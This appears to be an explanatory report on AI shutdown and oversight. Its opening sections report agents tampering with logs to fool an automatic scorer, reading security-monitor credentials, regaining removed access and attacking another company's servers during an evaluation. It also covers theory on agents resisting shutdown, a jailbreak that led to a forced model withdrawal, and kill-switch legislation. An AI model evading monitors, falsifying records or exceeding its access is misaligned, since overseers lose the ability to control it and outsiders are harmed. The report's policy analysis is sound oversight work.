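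Thornley shows that the more an agent cares about the distant future, the more it will give up now to control its shutdown button. Developers have a commercial reason to build patient agents like this, because they want agents that can work on long projects.

The theorems also suggest a possible solution, which is to build agents with incomplete preferences. An agent could prefer 101 points to 99 when both involve running on, yet have no preference between running on and shutting down, however many points were at stake. Small changes in the points would then give it no reason to interfere. Thornley has proposed training agents this way, and he and colleagues first tested the idea on simple simulated agents. It is still uncertain whether the method would work reliably in a frontier model, whose preferences nobody can write down or inspect directly.

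Perez, who cites Thornley as well as Orseau and Armstrong, concludes that engineers have made real progress on preventing models from resisting shutdown but have not found a robust solution. For now, a company cannot rely on a capable model to cooperate with its own shutdown.

### Protecting the monitor

A system that resists being stopped may try to defeat its monitor before anyone tries to shut it down. The July agents put much effort into falsifying evidence. METR and Redwood told Forlini that this included "a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions". The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to mislead human reviewers. It also found that none of the attempts it observed had altered the logs that its scorers and monitors read.

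Keeping those logs separate from the agents was valuable, but other parts of the monitoring were more exposed. According to Axios, the secrets that the agents read on 19 July included credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which had raised the alarm that day. An agent that knew how to use such credentials might be able to stop the tool from detecting its activity.

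OpenAI now advises organisations to assume that models may attack the controls, and to use several independent ones. A monitor should at least run on machines that the agents can't reach, with credentials stored elsewhere and logs that the agents can't edit. Outsiders can also help by looking for weaknesses. Axios reports that METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. Anthropic has fixed some of them.

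## The June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models

The US government has forced a company to take AI models out of service once, in June 2026. Researchers at another company had found a way around the safeguards on one of the models, and officials feared what people might do with it. No monitor had detected misbehavior by the models themselves.

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers against hacking requests. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for selected security teams.

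### From a phone call to a withdrawal

That week, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak for Fable, a way of wording requests that gets past the model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Jassy told Bessent that the hacking abilities of other companies' models worried him too. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five more companies had called officials by Friday morning.

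The government and Anthropic describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A person at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a "national security threat" without explaining it. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

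At 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties.

The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including the Americans it could in principle have kept serving. It also asked the cloud companies that offered the models to withdraw them. A copy of Amazon's status notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) shows that Anthropic had made this request by 9:26 p.m. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

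The shutdown was therefore complete only because Anthropic could not verify its users' citizenship. If it could have, all Americans, including any who intended to do harm, would have kept access to a model that the government considered too easy to misuse.

Anthropic withdrew the models less than five hours after the letter, which shows that a developer can stop a hosted model quickly when it chooses to comply. The company had not withdrawn them when officials merely asked, and did so only after an order backed by criminal penalties. If it had ignored the order too, the letter would not have cut off any users, and officials would have had to go to court or put pressure on the cloud companies. The episode also provides no evidence about stopping an open-weight model or a system that resists.

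### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls, which normally restrict sending goods and technical knowledge abroad. A new rule usually requires public notice and a comment period, but BIS can avoid both by privately notifying a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), but it had never used one to control access to an AI model.

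The rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". This is why the order applied to a French engineer in San Francisco, even one who worked for Anthropic.

The dispute is over whether someone who uses a model over the internet has received anything the rules cover. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might claim to control.

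| What the control covers | Whom it would affect | The main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anthropic employees who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Foreign users who obtain them | A ban on all use needs proof that the model's filters are inadequate |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Export controls have not traditionally covered online services |

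Lutnick's letter named the models themselves and was broad enough to cover any use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this hard to justify. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the weights or source code. BIS has classed cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and explained in 2016 that the mere possibility of access to a technology does not "release" it.

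Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking the model an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay compares this to reconstructing source code from a finished program, which a skilled engineer can do with much effort, yet the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, so some lawmakers evidently doubted that existing law was enough.

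The two provisions that Lutnick cited also fit his order poorly. One concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, whereas his order covered foreigners of every nationality. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had first consulted other agencies and given public notice, as they believed the law required (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that no such review was required, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

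Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter became public, thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", and the company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. These doubts did not affect the shutdown that night because Anthropic complied before arguing against the order.

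### How serious was the bypass?

The government described the jailbreak as serious. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put a consumer product ahead of safety. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing the flaw as isolated.

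Anthropic responded the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It said this had revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company argued that if every developer had to meet this standard, nobody could release a new model, since no one knows how to make one completely immune to jailbreaks.

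Anthropic published more detail after the dispute ended. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned. Every model Anthropic tested could do this too, even its small Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the order did not deprive attackers of any capability, because they could have used a model the Commerce Department had no power to withdraw.

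Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and supported this view. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what they found.

Anthropic's case is the more detailed of the two, but nearly all of it comes from the company, which also gave Moussouris the report. Its tests show that other models could reproduce what Amazon's researchers obtained from Fable, but they don't rule out that someone could have used the same technique to obtain more. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Fable's unique abilities.

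The government has offered much less evidence to weigh against this. Kessler told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and said that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), handles such assessments. S&P Global's account of his remarks includes no findings. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A short public report from CAISI on the jailbreak itself might have settled most of the argument.

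Officials had other grievances. The Washington Post reported, according to Herrera and Nolan, that Anthropic had given Mythos to about 50 organisations beyond the 111 the administration had approved, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right to expel the company. None of this shows that the security concern was a pretext, but without a neutral finding of fact, outsiders had no good way to rule that out.

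### What customers lost

Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have come to depend on it. Businesses whose software automatically adopts the newest model were most at risk of an immediate interruption, a danger National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out. They could switch to an older Claude model if somebody noticed what had happened and changed the setting.

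Computer security teams had a stronger complaint. More than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google wrote to Lutnick that he had "taken the best models away from defenders", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said companies were using Mythos to find weaknesses before attackers learned to do the same, and the ban left them less time to do so.

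The British member of parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him but describes no hospital where this affected patients. The harm to confidence is better documented. Marc Warner, head of the British AI company Faculty, said in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026) that "almost nobody took seriously" the idea that Washington could cut off access. France's former prime minister Édouard Philippe said that others can unplug any infrastructure they control. Politicians in several countries called for Europe to build its own models.

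Customers had little legal protection. According to a British legal article on Mondaq, Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend a service that the law prohibits, and they exclude any liability for the consequences. Hosting the model in a British data centre would not have helped, because the company could still have shut it down from abroad.

### Eighteen days to restart

By Sunday 14 June, Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington. The talks ended two days later without a result. On 18 June, members of Congress wrote to Lutnick asking what criteria he would use to restore access, how long it would take and who would decide. The government had published nothing that answered those questions.

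Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, including their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign staff use the model again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and that Fable remained under the ban. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, more than 18 days after its shutdown. Mythos's foreign partners waited longer while Anthropic discussed their access with the government.

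Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding work than before, and if Anthropic is right that the original behaviour was routine defence, much of what it blocks was never dangerous. Training and testing the classifier took days, so Anthropic could not have fixed the flaw within the 90 minutes allowed by the original ultimatum and could meet that deadline only by withdrawing the models.

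The classifier was only part of the settlement. Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the ban because Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks", according to the Financial Times, as cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The company promised the government early access to its most capable models, prompt warnings of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. These measures may be useful, but a developer whose model was banned next year could not tell from them what it would have to do to have the ban lifted.

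Nor could it tell what would get the model banned. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is, and is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They would score each jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
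- how easily other people could find it

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two criteria. It might score high on the third, since it seems to have needed only a simple request. The overall score would then depend on how much each criterion counts, which the June proposal left open. The companies drafting the scale would also be judged under it.

Anthropic and Rozenshtein both want Congress to replace such letters with a defined legal process. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He pointed to a June 2026 executive order that lets developers voluntarily show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. He said companies that decline now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

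## Laws and bills that would compel a shutdown

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the US government a defined legal process for stopping an AI system, which it lacked in June 2026. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9917. Perez calls it the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running AI system. Several AI safety advocacy groups support it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, one of those groups, argues in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that no law guarantees companies building the most powerful models "can actually shut a system down".

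The bill is only fifteen pages long and leaves many details to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which would act through the director of its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

### Who would have to comply

Under the text that Lieu submitted to the U.S. House of Representatives, the Act applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A developer that owns its chips can't escape by showing that it spent less. A company has to comply if it meets all of these conditions:

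- It runs such a system, or a product that incorporates one.
- It offers the system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the system in the previous calendar year.

The Act exempts anyone who runs or supplies a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

The revenue condition could exclude the newest models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model had no revenue in 2025. If each model counts as a separate technology, the Act could not have covered Fable 5 before January 2027. On that reading, a developer that replaces its models every few months might never have to comply for its latest one. A court might instead count all of a company's large models together, which is probably closer to what the sponsors wanted.

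DHS could also settle the matter itself, because it would have to revise both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after. Each time, it would have to consider the cost to small businesses, the models' relevance to national security and how developers make their weights available. A later secretary could use the same power to narrow the definitions.

### What companies would have to be able to do

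DHS would also have 90 days to issue a rule requiring each of these companies to keep the technical ability to:

- stop inference
- cut off users' access
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the secretary identifies as risky
- shut the system down

The drafters did not define how shutting down a system differs from stopping its inference. Their definition of the risks that justify suspending a user includes a mere breach of the company's terms of service.

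The bill says DHS only has to consider requiring milder steps, which are reducing a system's computing power, disabling individual capabilities, and moving customers to a backup system or an earlier version. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the first two as required. DHS also has to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The final rule might therefore contain the full graduated response or only the four abilities listed above.

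DHS would separately publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down. These would be due 180 days after enactment, three months after the binding rule is due, so companies might have to build their switches before the standards are published. Anadolu Agency notes that the bill gives officials no direct access to developers' servers, so a company would always have to carry out the shutdown order.

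### What counts as an incident

DHS could issue an order only after one of four kinds of "covered incident". The last column of the table compares each kind with the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, without yet considering the bill's exception for testing.

| Covered incident | Must harm have occurred? | Does the July break-in fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down | No | Doubtful. The agents regained access that staff had removed, but that is different from defying a shutdown instruction |
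| Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage | Yes | Nobody died, and DHS would have to establish the cost |
| A system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No | Arguable. The agents tried to falsify logs, mainly to fool an automatic scorer |
| Loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | No | Yes. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack another company |

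The bill gives several examples of loss of control, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions without permission or gains access to its own weights. But the basic definition sets no minimum level of seriousness. An agent that pursued the wrong goal while organizing someone's files could meet it, and the company would have 15 days from learning of the incident to report it to DHS. Any order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but the reporting duty has no such limit, so DHS could receive many trivial reports.

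A jailbreak that nobody has used to do harm does not fit any of the four kinds, so the Act would probably not have authorised the shutdown of Anthropic's models in June. Yet the sponsors' announcement cited both the June episode and the Hugging Face break-in as cases that the bill was meant to address, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*.

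### From the order to the courts

Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to consult the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determine that a covered incident had occurred. The order could require any of the four actions that companies must be able to take, or a milder step.

The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users and operators how the order might affect them, and confirm to DHS that it had complied, all "as soon as practicable." Perez notes that no other American proposal requires a company to preserve the weights and records. Investigators need them to find out what went wrong, and a company facing lawsuits might have an incentive to delete them. The bill sets no deadline in hours for the stop itself, so DHS would presumably have to put one in the order.

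DHS would also have to check the company's confirmation through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. Such a check would have been useful in July, when OpenAI believed it had shut down all work on a family of models but found another version still running six days later.

The company could appeal, but the order would remain in force in the meantime. Suppose DHS issues an order at noon on 1 March:

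1. The company has until noon on 3 March, 48 hours later, to ask the secretary to reconsider.
2. If it asks at the last moment, the secretary has five days, until noon on 8 March, to decide. If no decision comes by then, the answer counts as no.
3. The company has until 30 April, 60 days after the order, to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

The secretary who issued the order would also decide whether to reconsider it, so the court would provide the first independent review. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision, but the government would have to answer the company within a week. In June, by contrast, Anthropic waited 18 days for Commerce to lift its order, with no published timetable.

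A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions and up to $2 million a day for other violations. Before imposing either fine, DHS would have to give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and consider its good faith and whether it had reported itself. In an emergency, a court order would probably matter more than a fine. DHS could refer a case to the attorney general, who could sue even if the violation was only "about to occur".

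One clause could undermine the penalties. If a "technical defect" causes a violation and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery, the Act treats the violation as if it had not happened. The drafters may have had minor faults in mind, but a company whose kill switch failed during a disaster could argue that this, too, was a technical defect. It would then have a month to repair the switch and avoid any fine. An exception for emergency orders would close this gap.

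The public might learn little about any of this. DHS would have to report each order to Congress but would have no deadline for doing so, and companies' confidential submissions would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

### Would the Act have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

An event counts as a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The exception makes sense, because safety researchers want companies to provoke bad behaviour in the laboratory, and having to report every success might discourage them. But the Hugging Face agents were taking part in a test, and in late November Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the bill would cover an incident like theirs.

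OpenAI's lawyers could argue that it would not. The company stated at the time that the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation", and the agents were trying to score well in that evaluation even as they attacked Hugging Face. The bill defines red-teaming as requiring a "controlled environment" but does not define "other structured testing". If Congress had wanted to exempt only tests that remained under control, it could have required a controlled environment for both.

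DHS could reply that "outside of" should have its ordinary meaning. Once the agents reached the open internet and entered another company's servers, they had left the controlled environment, and nobody at Hugging Face had agreed to take part in a test. Courts often interpret a general phrase in light of the specific term before it, so "other structured testing" may also mean testing in a controlled setting. The sponsors' public statements support this reading, though they are limited evidence of how the exception came to be written. The sponsor's copy of the bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part.

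DHS has the better argument about the break-in, since entering a stranger's servers without permission isn't testing in any normal sense. Its case is weaker for what the agents did inside OpenAI. They took control of a shared file service in early July, and on 19 July they read hundreds of stored secrets. A court could easily decide that both were part of the test. But the agents took over the file service before the attack, when an order could have prevented the attack.

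Two state laws offer a better model for the exception. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which Perez also reviews, require developers to report serious incidents. One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Under that wording, a test of hacking ability would not excuse every other kind of misconduct that happened during it. (Neither state law gives anyone the power to stop the model.)

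The Act could not have prevented the break-in under either reading. OpenAI discovered its agents' involvement on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had cut them off, and its report to DHS would not have been due until 4 August.

### Unreleased and open-weight models

The Act may not cover models that a developer uses only internally. It applies to companies that make "such technology" available to others, which Broadband Breakfast interprets as covering only systems offered to third parties. One of the two models in the break-in had not been released.

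The bill can also be read more broadly, to cover unreleased models. Once a company has to comply because of a product it already sells, it must be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity". The bill defines that technology only by the cost of its computing power, so an unreleased model that cost more than $100 million would qualify. OpenAI could therefore have had duties covering its internal model because it was selling other ones. Congress could remove the doubt by adding the words "whether or not released".

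Open-weight models are a harder problem. A developer that only publishes weights for download probably doesn't provide a "hosted service" or anything similar, and it may earn little directly from the model. A cloud company that hosts the same model could be covered if it earned enough, but an order would end only its own service. Some developers both sell access to a model and publish its weights. DHS could order such a developer to shut the model down, but the developer couldn't stop the downloaded copies, and the bill does not specify whether their continued use would count as disobeying the order. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, handled this better by limiting a shutdown to copies and modified versions that the developer controlled.

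The order also goes only to the company that operates the system. Perez objects that the bill doesn't cover the companies that own the servers, supply the chips or provide the electricity. If the operator refused, or had lost control of its machines, DHS could not use this Act to order the data centre to disconnect them.

### An order that must wait for an incident

Congressman Ted Lieu's announcement of the bill, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), describes a power to slow or stop a system "that can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the secretary must first determine that an incident "has occurred".

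The exception for testing makes this limit more important, because the earliest evidence that a model is dangerous usually comes from tests, and a test result can't be a covered incident. If the Act had been in force in August, OpenAI's finding about Astra's hacking ability would not have allowed DHS to order anything.

DHS could issue an order before any harm occurred in three of the four kinds of incident, such as when a system concealed something from its monitors. The limit on acting early is most serious for misuse, where the bill may require ten deaths or $100 million in losses before the government can act.

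Perez would let an agency act to avert serious and imminent harm. This would be safer than requiring a past incident if officials judged risks well, but the June episode shows how little evidence they may offer for their judgement. A past incident at least gives a company and a court a definite fact to examine. One compromise would allow an order to prevent imminent harm, but it would expire within a few days unless the government produced its evidence.

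### When could the system restart?

The bill has no clause on restarting. An order would have no expiry date, and the bill doesn't specify what a company must fix or who decides whether it has done so. The company could appeal, but only against the original order. If it repaired its model in the third week, it would have missed the 48-hour deadline for reconsideration. It could still go to court, but a court might well uphold an order that was justified when DHS issued it.

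Nothing in the text forbids the secretary from writing restart conditions into each order. If an order had none, the company would have to negotiate a restart, as Anthropic did with the Commerce Department. Perez proposes that the law require every order to set such conditions and name the person who can certify that the company has met them. He also proposes that orders expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that they are necessary.

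### How other laws and bills compare

The main alternatives differ in who decides on a stop and what has to happen first.

| Measure | Who decides on a stop | What permits or requires it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, United States | The secretary of homeland security | An incident that has already occurred | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act, United States | The developer | The developer's own judgement | One senator blocked fast passage on 16 September |
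| SB 1047, California | The developer | Conditions the developer sets in advance | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| AI Act, Article 14, European Union | The person overseeing a high-risk system | That person's judgement | Enacted |
| Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60, South Korea | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Enacted |
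| Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12, Vietnam | The developer, the provider or a state agency | A serious incident | In force since March 2026 |

Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy stressed that the developer, not the government, would decide when to use it. He tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate skip the usual stages if no senator objects.

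Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing a broad requirement. He asked, "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. Thresholds like those in H.R. 9917 would answer much of Paul's objection, because few medical programs would come close to them, but they would not help a doctor whose program relied on a frontier model that had been shut down.

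Kennedy's approach would guarantee that a switch exists but not that anyone uses it. Perez's data on past incidents give the approach modest support. In 35 cases, nobody had a way to stop an autonomous system although one was possible, and in 30 of them the technology was missing. But only six of those 30 systems were software agents, and most of the others were vehicles and robots. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had the means to stop its agents but did not realise early enough that it should.

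California came close to a similar requirement two years earlier. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, covering any training run in progress as well as the finished model. In some circumstances, companies running large computing clusters would have needed the same ability, which H.R. 9917 doesn't require. Developers would also have had to describe in advance when they would shut a model down, taking into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

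Newsom returned to the subject with an order in September 2026, but California officials still have no power to demand an emergency shutdown.

*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reported that the British government rejected a kill switch in September. The government could use a switch to disconnect a dangerous system from British data centres or customers, although it could not stop a model running in Texas. That limited power might be worth having while other countries decide what to do.

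### Stop buttons in the EU and South Korea

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a stop button only for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose among job applicants. The button must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state", which the Act doesn't define. Perez notes that no public authority can press the button.

Other articles give the authorities less direct powers. A business using a high-risk system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and must notify the supplier and the national authority. The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Perez found no other binding provision that covers the general-purpose models on which other products run. This provision governs whether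 a model may be on the market and includes no emergency procedure for stopping one within hours.

The EU rules can also put the duty on the wrong company. If a business substantially modifies a high-risk system or sells it under its own name, the law may treat that business as the supplier. It must then take corrective action when something goes wrong, even if another company trained the model and still runs it. The Act requires the original company to cooperate, but mainly in showing that the product meets the rules.

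South Korea's provision looks stronger. Since 2020, the head of any central government agency has been able to require developers, suppliers and users to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". Anyone who receives such an order must comply unless they have good cause not to. Officials can act before an incident occurs, whereas under H.R. 9917 they would have to wait for one.

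But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function. An agency might demand a shutdown that a company has no means of carrying out, and the company could reasonably call that good cause for not complying. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the government and no office is responsible for preparing to use it. South Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, mentions the emergency shutdown only in a clause that funds research into how it might work.

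### Seven binding requirements out of forty

Perez found binding requirements in seven of forty laws, treaties, standards and company policies: the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's law, two South Korean laws, two Chinese regulations and California's AI Transparency Act.

Four of the seven have little to do with stopping a dangerous system. The California law concerns labels on AI-generated content. If a customer alters a system so that it can no longer add them, the developer must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours, but the system keeps running for everyone else. The two Chinese regulations are mainly about controlling information. One lets regulators suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct violations. The other covers chatbots that imitate people and requires providers to limit or stop the service and keep the records if they discover a major security threat. South Korea's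 newer law lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

The remaining laws, in the EU and Vietnam and the older one in South Korea, provide a way to stop a system in operation. Perez considers Vietnam's the most complete because it gives developers, suppliers and state agencies roles after a serious incident.

"Seven out of forty" slightly understates how far the law provides for compulsory shutdowns. Perez counts thirteen very similar American statutes on companion chatbots separately, and none of them contains a binding stop requirement. Counting them as one entry would reduce the total to 28 and raise the share with a binding requirement from 18% to 25%. He also leaves out laws on particular activities, such as the Texas rule that lets officials suspend the authorisation of an unsafe self-driving vehicle. But these choices don't affect his more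 important finding, that no law in force lets an authority order a stop at the servers, chips or power supply an AI system depends on.

### Prospects in Congress

H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Perez lists Moran as its only cosponsor. Lieu wants the House to pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January. If the bill has not become law by then, it will expire and someone will have to introduce it again.

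Other federal bills would mostly produce information. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in late June, would require developers to report safety incidents (Nextgov/FCW, *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would add published risk plans and reviews by independent organisations. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the bill was in the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. These duties could give DHS the evidence it would need for an order under H.R. 9917, but would not give it the authority to issue one.

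As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new risk disclosure, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. A state shutdown power doesn't clearly fall under any of those subjects, so California might still be able to create one. Trahan is rewriting the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

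Kennedy's bill can still go through the ordinary legislative stages in the Senate. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that there was no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill, Josh Hawley's safety bill, or Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence.

The election has made some kind of law more likely. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Lieu will join the House leadership as caucus chair, and Moran will co-chair a new cross-party group on AI safety with more than two dozen members. However, 56 senators are four short of the 60 needed to end debate on most bills, and President Trump could veto any bill that Congress passes.

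## What a shutdown would disrupt, and how to stop and restart safely

A shutdown ordered under these laws would also cut off customers who had done nothing wrong, and an abrupt stop could be dangerous for some of them. If a bank uses a model to check each payment for fraud and the model goes offline, the bank's software will either block every payment or let every payment through, depending on how a programmer set it up. An agent that stops halfway through copying a hospital's records to a new system may leave out a patient's allergy.

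### How much already depends on AI services

Accidental outages give some idea of how disruptive a shutdown would be. On 10 June 2025, after a routine update disconnected many of OpenAI's servers from their network, error rates peaked at about 35% for ChatGPT and 25% for the interface that other companies' software uses. Full recovery took more than 15 hours, according to OpenAI. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) records about 20 hours of trouble across seven regions in March 2026 with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that Microsoft offers through its own cloud.

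Shorter failures are common. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) lists 78 minutes of errors, and the same tracker's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) lists almost four and a half hours.

A customer with accounts at both companies could have switched from one to the other on either of those days. Switching would have been harder on 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed at overlapping times. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reports that Grok was down longest, for 3 hours and 37 minutes. Nearly 38,000 people in the United States reported problems with ChatGPT, according to Gândul's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini și Grok au avut probleme*. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap* found no sign of a common cause, so the overlap may have been a coincidence.

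Insider.gr's *Έπεσαν ChatGTP, Grok, Claude και Gemini* reported that the programming tool Cursor also went down because it relies on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A company can therefore depend on a model without having a contract with the model's developer.

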